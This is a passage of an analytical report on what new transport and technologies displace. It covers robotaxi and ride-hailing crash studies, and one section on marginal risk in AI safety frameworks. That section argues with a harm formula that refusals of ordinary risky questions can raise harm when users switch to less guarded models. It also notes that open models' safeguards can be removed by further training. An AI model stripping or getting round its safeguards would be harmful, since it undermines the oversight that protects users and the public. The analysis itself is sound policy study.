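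That ratio depended on three Waymo crashes. City Journal, a policy magazine that criticized the study, gives the underlying figures as three crashes in 220 million miles for Waymo and 16 in 1.75 billion miles for the for-hire fleet. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been the same as the fleet's. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the fleet, and the researchers acknowledged that the two rates might be comparable.

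*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three crashes. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line of cars at 98 miles per hour. The crash killed someone in another car, which was pushed into the Waymo. Dropping such crashes from Waymo's record would be unfair unless they were also dropped from the for-hire record. But with only three crashes, one like this can decide the result even though it shows almost nothing about how the robotaxi drives.

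A more serious problem was that the study used two definitions of a serious injury. As City Journal explains, the citywide count included injuries such as concussions and fractures, while the for-hire count covered only injuries that threatened life or were likely to cause lasting impairment. For all vehicles in New York, the study counted about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one. For the for-hire fleet, it counted only 16 such crashes, 15 of them fatal. If the fleet had the citywide ratio, it would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about one-eighth of the fleet's. This correction is rough because the true ratio for taxis may differ. The mismatch also undermines the claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than average.

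Waymo also objected to applying its record in one place to another. None of its passenger service was in New York, where low speed limits reduce crashes.

The researchers soon retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in city agencies' data and definitions for serious for-hire crashes, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). A few weeks later they published a revised version, which found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87 percent fewer crashes with a death or serious injury, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). Both versions used the same comparator, so the reversal came from the data.

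The argument for comparing robotaxis with professional drivers still holds after the retraction. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging, but still says companies should make that comparison before they receive a license. Vital City, a New York policy journal, agrees that robotaxis would displace professional drivers, and asks for public crash reports with standard definitions of severity.

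For passengers who would otherwise take a taxi, this is a better benchmark than the average driver. It doesn't help with passengers who would otherwise take the subway, and there may be many of them in New York. Vital City also proposes sending the first robotaxis to neighborhoods far from the subway, mainly to give residents better transport. This would probably also improve the displacement mix, because fewer passengers would come from trains, although many households there have no car and might make extra trips.

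### Marginal risk

A general-purpose AI model does too many things to be compared with a single human job. When developers assess dangerous uses, such as help with a cyberattack, they often compare the model with existing tools to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what those tools already pose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

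Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open models, which anyone can download and run. They asked how far such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes their method in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
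2. Analyze the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyze the defenses that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Analyze how hard it is to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For scam emails, the second and third steps would cover the scams that criminals already write by hand and the filters that already catch them.

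Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of most of them. They judged that risk to be low in some cases, including the automated search for weaknesses in software. That judgment applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defenses developed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

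A randomized trial can measure part of the difference directly. Researchers give volunteers a task that stands in for one stage of a misuse, such as planning a laboratory procedure. They randomly assign some volunteers to use the internet alone and others to use the internet and an AI model. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in success between the groups is evidence of what the model adds. Researchers also have to decide whether the internet-only group may use the AI answers that search engines now offer or open models that people can download, because that choice changes what the trial compares.

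Such a trial measures how often people succeed once they try, but a model may also lead more people to try. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts succeed with the internet and 12 percent with the model. If 100 people would make an attempt either way, the model adds two successes. If it also attracts 50 people who would otherwise have found the task too hard to begin, it adds six more. The trial cannot measure this second effect, called induced use, because the researchers have asked every volunteer to try.

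The size of the original risk also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

### Whether refusals send users to less guarded models

Critics of cautious AI models argue that a refusal may do more harm than an answer, because the user can put the same question to a model with fewer safeguards. The displacement calculation can test this. Let *g* be the harm of the guarded model's answer, *u* the harm of the less guarded model's answer and *h* the harm if the user gives up. If a share *w* of refused users switch, and *u* is larger than *h*, a refusal raises expected harm when:

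w > (g − h) / (u − h)

This has the same form as the break-even share. Suppose someone asks about combining two recreational drugs. A guarded model's careful answer, with warnings, has a harm of 0.2, and the other model's careless answer has a harm of 1. If giving up is harmless, a refusal does more harm than the careful answer once more than 20 percent of users switch to the other model. If giving up has a harm of 0.1, because some people will take the drugs without any advice, the threshold falls to 11 percent.

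The result is different when the information itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon. The guarded model cannot make its answer much safer without making it useless, so *g* is about equal to *u*. The threshold is then 100 percent, and refusing cannot raise harm, though it achieves nothing if everyone switches. If the guarded model is also the more capable one, its answer would be more dangerous than its rival's, and refusing reduces harm even if everyone switches.

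The argument therefore supports careful answers to many ordinary risky questions but gives little reason to answer the most dangerous ones. It also depends on how many people switch. Less guarded models do exist. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can train an open model further to remove its safeguards, and that its developer cannot easily monitor them. But running such a model may take skill and computing power, which will put some people off. However, a user who leaves after one refusal may also take later questions to the less guarded model, including ones the first model would have answered more safely. A developer that counted only the refused question would overlook any harm from the later answers.

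### Whether comparison with rivals lets standards slip

Some companies apply similar reasoning to their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that several safety frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. The idea is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little misuse if people can easily get a similar model without them. This assumes that nearly everyone blocked by a safeguard will switch to the other model.

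*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a clause of this kind because it makes the risk a company will tolerate depend on what other companies do. The reviewers want each company to fix its tolerance in advance and set its safeguards to match.

The dispute is partly about the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. With a post-AI baseline, small increases can add up. If a rule lets each new model carry 10 percent more risk than the most dangerous one on the market, the risk can more than double after eight releases, although every model passed. The second release would have failed against the original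 baseline, because its risk was 21 percent higher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

The open-weight framework of 2026 proposes the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only lighter measures for those well below them. As the best closed models improve, an open model with the same capabilities would need less testing. This makes sense if stronger models have already made the same misuse easy or if defenses have improved, but less so if the stronger models are well guarded, because a downloadable model may then be the easiest one to misuse.

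*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a further problem, which arises when companies include models that their rivals have yet to release in the baseline. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models and each counts the other's, each finds that its own model adds no risk, even though the two together create all of it. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept of marginal risk can justify unacceptable risk-taking in this way. The discussion under it considers three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 percent with all three developers and 96 percent with any two, so each could truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

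A post-AI baseline is still suitable for some purposes, despite these examples. If a dangerous model is already public, withholding a similar one may prevent very little harm, and a pre-AI baseline would attribute an existing risk to the second release. It matters whether the risk from the rival model is permanent. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, but the developer of a closed one can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. If that happened, a company that had weakened its own safeguards to match the rival's would have the most dangerous model on the market.

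The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (French for "globally at least as good") also uses existing systems as the baseline. A new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as the best systems become safer. The competitor clauses, by contrast, can only loosen requirements, because their benchmark is a rival with weaker safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with standard tools such as web search but opposes comparing a new model with every available model, because some widespread models lack sufficient safeguards and can cause serious harm.

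An absolute limit does not depend on a comparator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers would find such a limit hard to apply, since GovAI considers total risk generally harder to measure than marginal risk. They could more easily compare every release with both the previous model and the tools people had at the start. In the example above, the eighth model would be 10 percent riskier than the seventh and 114 percent riskier than the original tools.

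## What ride-hailing replaced and what happened to road deaths

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft let people order a car and driver through a phone app. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010, and by the end of 2014 such companies operated in 80 percent of US cities with at least 100,000 people. Their passengers would otherwise have traveled by private car, taxi or bus, walked, or stayed home. Ride-hailing has been studied more closely than any other new way of traveling that replaced such a mix of alternatives.

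### What passengers would have done instead

Clewlow and Mishra surveyed adults in seven large US metropolitan areas, including New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, for *Disruptive Transportation* (2017). They collected 4,094 responses in two rounds between 2014 and 2016, matched the sample to each area's population by age, gender and income, and based their results on the second round. They asked ride-hailing users which alternatives they would use for their Uber and Lyft trips if neither service were available. Only 21 percent of adults had used ride-hailing apps themselves, so these answers come from a much smaller group than the full sample.

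If each user counts equally, 49 percent of ride-hailing trips would otherwise have been made on foot, by bicycle or by transit, or not made at all. Giving frequent users more weight raises the figure to 61 percent. The higher figure is the better estimate of the displacement mix, because the mix is a share of uses, not users.

For *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior* (Henao, Marshall and Janson, 2019), one of the researchers drove for Lyft and Uber around Denver for 14 weeks in the fall of 2016. He gave 416 rides and collected 311 surveys from passengers during the trip. The key question was how they would have made that trip without Lyft or Uber.

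The table compares the two surveys. Its last column weights the Denver answers by the distance each passenger rode.

| Alternative | Seven areas, share of trips | Denver, share of trips | Denver, share of passenger miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some kind of car, including taxis | 39% | 52% | 67% |
| Public transit | 15% | 22% | 19% |
| Walking or cycling | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| No trip | 22% | 12% | 9% |
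| Other | – | 2% | 2% |

Denver passengers who would otherwise have driven alone rode 11 miles on average, while those who would have walked or cycled rode 2. Cars therefore make up a larger share of the replaced miles than of the replaced trips. For a study of deaths, weighting trips by distance is probably better, since a crash is more likely on a longer drive.

Both questions concern the short run. About 13 percent of the Denver passengers said they owned fewer cars because of ride-hailing. Someone who has sold a car may truthfully answer "the bus", but might have kept the car and driven if Uber had never existed.

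Uber and Lyft left Austin in 2016 in a dispute over background checks for drivers, which made it possible to ask riders what they actually did instead. In a survey cited by Henao and colleagues, 41 percent of respondents switched to a personal vehicle and 3 percent to transit, while 9 percent bought a car. These figures suggest that ride-hailing had replaced more driving than transit use there. But the respondents were not a representative sample, and at least five other ride-hailing companies were still operating, so many people could switch to another app.

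### When ride-hailing feeds transit

A ride to a train station can add a transit trip instead of replacing one. Clewlow and Mishra found that ride-hailing users reported a net 6 percent drop in bus use and a 3 percent drop in light rail use, but a 3 percent increase in commuter rail use.

In *Substitution or Complement?*, Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025) used company records to classify 16.9 million ride-hailing trips made in Shanghai in September 2022. They counted a trip as feeding transit if the passenger had entered a station as the pickup point or destination, which was true of 9.2 percent of trips. They counted a trip as replaceable by transit if a route existed that met limits on walking distance, transfers, cost and extra time. With limits of a 400-meter walk and 15 extra minutes, 9.1 percent of trips qualified, but other reasonable limits gave figures from 5 to 22 percent.

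Trips that fed transit were more common in the suburbs, and their share was highest between 1.5 and 3 kilometers from an ordinary metro station, which is a long walk but a short drive. Replaceable trips were concentrated in the city center, and their share fell sharply as the distance to the nearest bus hub grew from 0.5 to 1 kilometer.

Earlier studies had found that a smaller share of ride-hailing trips connected passengers to transit and a larger share could have been made by transit. In Chicago in 2019 and 2020, those shares were about 2 percent and 47 percent. Jin and colleagues attribute the change to a more mature market and a larger transit network, though differences in how researchers classify trips may explain part of it. Without ride-hailing, a passenger with a good bus route nearby might still have driven, so these records alone are not enough to determine how much ride-hailing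 replaced each mode of travel.

### Empty miles and drunk drivers

The Denver study also measured how much driving the service added. For every 100 miles with a passenger, the driver covered another 69 alone, 42 of them while waiting for or traveling to the next passenger and 27 on the way home after a shift. This estimate is cautious, because he parked as soon as he could after each ride and refused distant pickups, but it comes from one driver in one city.

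The surveyed rides required 3,618 vehicle miles. Henao and colleagues estimated that the same passengers' travel would have required 1,972 vehicle miles without ride-hailing, so the service increased driving by 83.5 percent. Passengers who would otherwise have taken transit accounted for 45 percent of the increase. Even those who would have driven alone caused 40 percent more driving, because ride-hailing drivers also travel without passengers.

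Such a large increase need not cause more deaths if ride-hailing replaced enough drunk driving. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) cites research that found drunk drivers to be roughly ten times as dangerous as sober ones.

By a rough calculation, the Denver rides caused as much harm as the travel they replaced if passengers would otherwise have driven drunk for about 183 miles, or 27 percent of the 670 miles they would have driven alone. This assumes that a sober vehicle mile causes 1 unit of harm, a drunk one causes 10, and walking and transit cause none. The rides then cause 3,618 units. The travel they replaced would have caused 1,972 units if all the driving were sober, plus 9 more for each mile driven drunk.

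That share may be plausible late on a Saturday night, but not on a weekday morning. In the seven-area survey, 38 percent of users regularly took ride-hailing to bars and parties. Among users who owned a car, 33 percent said the main reason they did not drive was that they might drink. Some of them would have called a taxi or stayed sober, so fewer than 33 percent would have driven drunk. Ride-hailing could plausibly reduce road deaths at some hours and increase them at others.

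### The study that found more deaths

In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) studied 2,970 US cities and towns, 1,199 of which gained ride-hailing between 2001 and 2016, the years the study covered. They got launch dates from Uber and Lyft and records of every fatal crash from a federal database. They compared the change in deaths after a launch with the change over the same period in places without the service, allowing for each city's population, income and existing trend in crashes.

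Deaths rose by about 3.6 percent after ride-hailing arrived. The estimate was about 1.8 percent without separate trends for each city, 3.3 percent with more flexible trends, and roughly 5 percent when the researchers used whole metropolitan areas as the unit of analysis. All the increases were statistically significant. Fatal crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists rose by about 2.5 percent, so the harm extended to people who never used the service. If ride-hailing spread nationwide, a 3 percent increase would mean 987 additional deaths a year.

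Smartphones spread at the same time, and drivers distracted by them could also explain the increase. But the increase remained after Barrios and colleagues controlled for local mobile-phone sales and Google searches about smartphones, though neither measures phone use while driving.

The researchers also found that miles driven on main city streets in 99 urban areas rose by about 1.6 percent after ride-hailing launched. Traffic delays also increased. New car registrations rose by at least 3 percent, probably because some people bought cars to drive for the companies. Since deaths rose about twice as much as miles, the researchers suspected that the average quality of driving had fallen too. Their evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from the types of cars that crashed. Crashes became more common among newer four-door cars, which the companies accept, but not among two-door cars,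 which they don't.

Deaths in drunk-driving crashes did not fall. The study found that such crashes increased by about 1.5 percent, but the increase was only weakly significant.

### The study that found fewer deaths

Unlike earlier researchers, Anderson and Davis had Uber's own monthly trip counts for each census tract, an area of about 4,000 people. The data run from mid-2012 to the start of 2017. They exclude New York City and Seattle, where the authorities publish trip counts that anyone could have used to work out Uber's true figures from the rescaled ones.

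The researchers tested whether fatal crashes became less likely where Uber use grew more. Because most trips cross several tracts, they measured each tract's exposure by Uber activity within ten miles, giving closer trips more weight. They compared each tract with itself over time and removed changes common to all tracts in a given month.

In the half of tracts with the most Uber use, Uber use at its average 2019 level reduced alcohol-related deaths by 6.1 percent. The reported t-statistic of 3.6 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 percent. Across the roughly 45,000 tracts with any Uber use, the reduction was 4.8 percent, with an interval of about 2 to 8 percent. The estimated reduction in all traffic deaths was 4.0 percent.

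If the effect comes from keeping drunk people from driving, it should be largest at night. The timing supports this less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. About 60 percent of the estimated reduction in alcohol-related crashes occurred between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., but those hours normally account for about 75 percent of alcohol-related deaths. Estimates for narrower periods, such as weekend nights, also showed reductions, but not all were statistically significant.

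### Why the two studies disagree

Anderson and Davis blame the use of launch dates. Launch dates don't distinguish a city with a handful of Uber drivers from one with thousands, or a downtown from a distant suburb. In their data, launch dates explained only about 3 percent of the variation in Uber use between tracts. When they used launch dates instead of trip counts, some of their eight estimates were positive and others negative, and none were significant.

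Launch dates are a poor measure of how much people used ride-hailing, which could explain why earlier studies based on them reached such different results. Two national studies found no association with deaths or drunk driving, and another found an increase or a decrease depending on the statistical model. Studies of California and of New York City found reductions. Poor measurement explains a significant increase less well, because random error in measuring exposure usually pulls an estimate toward zero. Barrios and colleagues also found more deaths where people searched Google more often for Uber and Lyft. Search frequency is a rough measure of use, but a better one than a launch date.

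The mix of travel that ride-hailing replaced may explain some of the difference. In the launch-date study, the increase in deaths was concentrated in cities where more people had used public transit before ride-hailing arrived. In the quarter of cities with the least transit use, fatal crashes involving pedestrians fell. We would expect this pattern if ride-hailing replaced buses and trains in the first group and private cars in the second. The researchers note that rides to and from stations could also produce it.

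The trip-count study left out New York, which might have made Uber look safer because so many New Yorkers use transit. But one of the studies that found fewer deaths covered New York, and an analysis by the news site FiveThirtyEight found that Uber mostly replaced taxis there. A city's transit use is therefore only a rough guide to what ride-hailing replaced.

The two designs may also count different harms. A study based on launch dates includes any change across a city once the service arrives, including congestion and the miles drivers cover on their way home. The trip-count study measures exposure by where passengers board. In Denver, the average drive home at the end of a shift was 12 miles, which could take a driver into a tract with little recorded activity. Any crash there would add to the total for the comparison tracts and make the busy ones look safer. But a study based on launch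 dates also includes changes unrelated to ride-hailing, such as a local boom that brings more traffic.

The choice of years also affects estimates for drunk driving. Federal officials changed how they recorded alcohol-related crashes in 2008, which produced a sudden artificial drop. Barrios and colleagues found that ride-hailing appeared to reduce drunk-driving deaths when they included earlier years without city trends, but not when they started in 2008 or added the trends. This problem may undermine some older studies, but not the trip-count study, whose main comparison begins in 2012.

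Later work has not settled the question. Barrios and colleagues' study, published in a journal in 2023, still reported an increase in deaths. *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a later version of the trip-count study that estimates ride-hailing reduces all traffic deaths by 5.4 percent where it operates. Trip counts measure exposure much better, so the evidence that ride-hailing reduces drunk-driving deaths seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that it doesn't. The effect on all deaths is less certain, especially in cities with good transit. Neither study observed what individual passengers would otherwise have done, and neither could link a death to the trip that ride-hailing replaced.

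### A free chauffeur for a week

Ride-hailing passengers pay for each trip, and the car leaves when they get out. A household that owned a self-driving car could send it on errands or have it drive home empty. Mustapha Harb and colleagues simulated this in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018) by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free service from a human chauffeur in one week. They also tracked the participants' travel in the weeks before and after. Vehicle miles rose by 83 percent during the chauffeur week.

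*Glimpse of the Future* (2022) describes a later, larger trial with 43 households in the Sacramento region. Thirty-four had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two weeks, again for 60 hours a week. The researchers chose households that differed in how much they drove, where they lived and whether anyone had trouble getting around.

Total vehicle miles rose by 60 percent while the chauffeurs were available. More than half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, so at least 19 percent of all vehicle miles that week had no household member aboard. Transit trips fell by 70 percent, ride-hailing trips by 55 percent, cycling trips by 38 percent and walking trips by 10 percent. If crash harm rises in proportion to miles, a self-driving car would have to be at least 37.5 percent safer per mile than the cars these households used before to offset the extra driving.

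The added miles had some value. Households with members who had difficulty traveling were among those with the largest percentage increases, and some of their added trips were presumably ones they had long wanted to make.

A permanent self-driving car might have a smaller effect. The chauffeur was free, while an owner would have to pay for the car's wear and energy. Households with only a week or two of service also had reason to save up errands and try things out, and that novelty would fade. Other limits of the trial would make its estimate too low. Sixty hours is only about a third of a week, some people may hesitate to send a human driver on a trivial errand, and nobody moves farther from work because of a one-week trial. The experiments also imitated a household-owned car. A robotaxi company charges for every ride and has a reason to limit its empty miles, so the 60 percent increase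 is a poor forecast for a paid fleet.

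## Robotaxis: what they replace and whether total harm falls

Waymo publishes how far its robotaxis drive and must report their crashes to the federal government, so researchers know its crash rate fairly well. They know much less about how its passengers would otherwise have traveled.

### Crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, or 82 percent fewer. The count includes any crash that injured someone, inside the Waymo or outside it, regardless of who was at fault. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 93 percent rarer, and those that injured a cyclist were 86 percent rarer.

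Waymo had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. Because Waymo's count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly lie anywhere between 85 and 99 percent, assuming the human rate is exact. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough to produce a meaningful one.

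The size of the reduction depends heavily on the local human rate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The human rate also includes an allowance for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32 percent. Without that allowance, the overall human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes that set off an airbag, and those were also 82 percent less frequent.

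The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash record for 2021 to 2024, when its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. Because companies had to report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

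IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also reports that injury crashes were 81 percent rarer, very close to Waymo's figure. It gives rates by city for all police-reportable crashes, which were 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. Only 64 driverless crashes across the four cities were police-reportable, so none of the city figures is precise, and Austin's is based on the least driving.

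An early comparison by Waymo's researchers showed the same gap between minor and serious crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Part of the gap probably comes from underreporting by human drivers. The institute estimates that people leave about half of their crashes unreported, and Teoh and colleagues compared the crashes people did report with all the Waymo crashes that should have been reported. The 68 percent figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

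This evidence covers only Waymo. Zoox and Tesla do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so a city that allows robotaxis in general cannot assume that every operator will match Waymo's crash rate.

### Empty miles

Waymo's crash rates cover all the miles its cars drive, with or without a passenger, and California makes operators report the two kinds separately. Using these reports, Abdelhalim found in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* that the cars carried a passenger for 53.6 percent of the 86 million miles they drove from August 2023 to December 2025. The share rose from 36 percent in the first month as the service grew, then leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025.

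If 56 percent of a robotaxi's miles are driven with a passenger, it drives about 1.8 miles for each passenger-carrying mile. Its injury-crash rate per mile driven is 0.18 times the human rate, so its rate per passenger-carrying mile is 0.18 / 0.56, or about 0.32 times that of a private car. The private car's rate is the same on both measures because its driver is always traveling somewhere. The robotaxi's reduction in injury crashes is therefore 82 percent per mile driven but 68 percent per passenger-carrying mile.

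The share of miles with a rider has since dropped. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles had no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Miles with no ride assigned rose by half while rides fell 3 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new territory. With 52 percent of miles occupied, the ratio to a private car is 0.34.

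The correction for empty miles almost disappears if the passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber, because Ubers also drive empty. The Denver ride-hailing driver described earlier covered 69 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger. If such drivers crash as often per mile as the average driver, an Uber's crash rate per passenger-carrying mile is 1.69 times that of a private car. Waymo's rate, 0.32 times that of a private car, is then 0.19 times the Uber's, nearly the same as the uncorrected 0.18.

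The result changes a little with the city. In a report described by Streetsblog, Hunter College and Open Plans counted 0.71 empty miles per occupied mile for Waymo in California and 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York, which gives a ratio of 0.20. The result would change more if for-hire drivers were safer than the average driver, because an Uber's rate would then be lower.

Driving empty takes away about a sixth of Waymo's safety advantage over a private car, and Waymo's crash counts already include crashes in empty cars. The transport writer David Zipper therefore goes too far when he comments, in Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* (2026), that the empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of robotaxi companies.

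Robotaxis have no driver to injure and often travel empty. The engineer Phil Koopman would expect them to do about a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, since both carry a passenger about half the time but a taxi always carries a driver too. Some critics consider this an unfair advantage in the crash statistics, and it would matter if the statistics were a test of driving skill, but removing the driver does reduce total harm. Lower occupancy also explains little of Waymo's record, because the reduction is just as large for crashes that set off airbags, which happens in empty cars too.

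Robotaxis could drive empty more in dense cities, where parking is scarce. In California, Waymo's cars are parked for about 58 percent of the time they have no passengers, but New York has far fewer free spaces. The Hunter College report estimates that each 1 percent drop in parked time would raise empty driving by 1.5 percent.

### What passengers would otherwise have done

There is much less evidence on what robotaxi trips replace. The closest thing to direct observation comes from emailed receipts. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses them to follow 268 established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who started using Waymo's app in the second half of 2025. It compares them with 9,493 Uber riders in the same places who never used the app.

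Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8 percent among riders who adopted Waymo and 13.2 percent among those who didn't. If Waymo had mostly replaced Uber, the gap should have been larger. Over the same period, adopters' total rides with Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, while the others' total fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Had adopters' total fallen at the same rate, they would have taken about 20 rides each, roughly five fewer than they did.

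Those five rides may have replaced drives, bus trips or evenings at home, and receipts cannot show which. Waymo may not even have caused them, since someone who starts a new job or relationship may go out more and try a new service for that reason. The adopters also started out taking 72 percent more Uber trips than the comparison group. Still, the figures don't support the common assumption that Waymo rides simply replace Uber rides.

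Uber has told its investors much the same. Streetsblog's *Waymo Means Way Mo' Cars, According To Uber Docs* reports that the company expects driverless cars to expand the ride-hailing market and says its business is growing fast in Austin and Atlanta, where its app offers Waymo's cars. Uber has an interest in persuading shareholders that Waymo is not taking its customers.

Survey researchers have so far asked more about who rides in robotaxis than about what those rides replaced. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala describe a national survey of 8,567 adults in early 2026. About 7 percent had ridden in a self-driving car. The share was 12.6 percent in the highest income group and 3.4 percent in the lowest. Richer people are more likely to own a car, so rides at present would more often replace driving, which favors a reduction in total harm. Lower fares could then attract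 more people who now take the bus, which would make a reduction less likely as the service spread.

Data on human-driven ride-hailing in California are probably the best proxy for the missing robotaxi data. A study reported by 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, used an app to record the trips of 9,600 Californians. More than half of their ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or added new vehicle miles. Transit was the mode they replaced most often, and 5.8 percent of the trips would not otherwise have been taken. If robotaxis have the same mix, somewhat less than half of their trips replace a car or taxi.

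UT Arlington's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026) reports that Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly combined about 25 earlier studies forecasting how self-driving cars would affect total driving, and found an average increase of 5.95 percent in vehicle miles. The increase was 5.3 percent for shared vehicles, such as robotaxis, and 6.9 percent for unshared ones. The chauffeur experiments described earlier produced far larger increases, but they simulated a household-owned car.

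Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that the combined studies are mostly simulations and old travel surveys. Many of the models assume that automation makes an hour in the car less burdensome or tiring, and a model with that assumption will nearly always predict more travel. Few models use data on how robotaxi passengers actually behave. The criticism seems right, and it makes the 6 percent estimate unreliable, but it doesn't show that the real figure is lower.

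City totals can't show whether robotaxis reduce total harm either. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. But if every mile Waymo has driven in the Bay Area had replaced a mile by an average San Francisco driver, its published rates imply that it would have kept about 500 vehicles out of injury crashes over several years, including crashes that nobody would have reported. Ordinary year-to-year variation in the city's totals could easily hide an effect of that size.

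### Robotaxis compared with buses and trains

A robotaxi can be much safer than a human-driven car and still be more dangerous than a bus. How much more dangerous depends on whether one counts deaths or injuries. In the American figures that Morency and colleagues cite, bus occupants die at about 0.015 times the rate of car occupants. In the Norwegian figures they cite, bus occupants suffer nonfatal injuries at about 0.23 times the rate of car occupants. The countries differ, but a large gap between the two measures is plausible because a bus is heavy and protects its passengers in a collision, while standing passengers can fall when it brakes.

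The Streetsblog article on San Francisco describes public transportation as 95 percent safer than vehicles but doesn't specify an outcome. That would be a ratio of 0.05. This report has no better figure for trains, and the ratio surely varies between a subway and a tram that shares the street with cars. The calculations below use 0.05 and 0.23 as plausible values for transit.

The table applies the break-even formula to three outcomes, assuming that all passengers would otherwise have driven or taken transit. The harm of a private car trip is set to 1, and 56 percent of Waymo's miles have a passenger.

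| Outcome | Waymo, per mile driven | Waymo, per occupied mile | Break-even share, transit at 0.05 | Break-even share, transit at 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death or serious injury | 0.05 | 0.09 | 4% | 0% |
| Crash with any injury | 0.18 | 0.32 | 28% | 12% |
| Police-reportable crash | 0.32 | 0.57 | 55% | 44% |

For robotaxis to reduce total injury crashes, then, at least 12 to 28 percent of their passenger miles must replace private car travel. The required share is 32 percent if the other passengers would have done something harmless instead. In the ride-hailing surveys from the previous section, cars of some kind accounted for 39 percent of the replaced trips in the seven metropolitan areas and 67 percent of the replaced miles in Denver, both above the required share. If robotaxis replace a similar mix of travel, they probably reduce injury crashes in total, though the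 seven-area figure leaves only a small margin.

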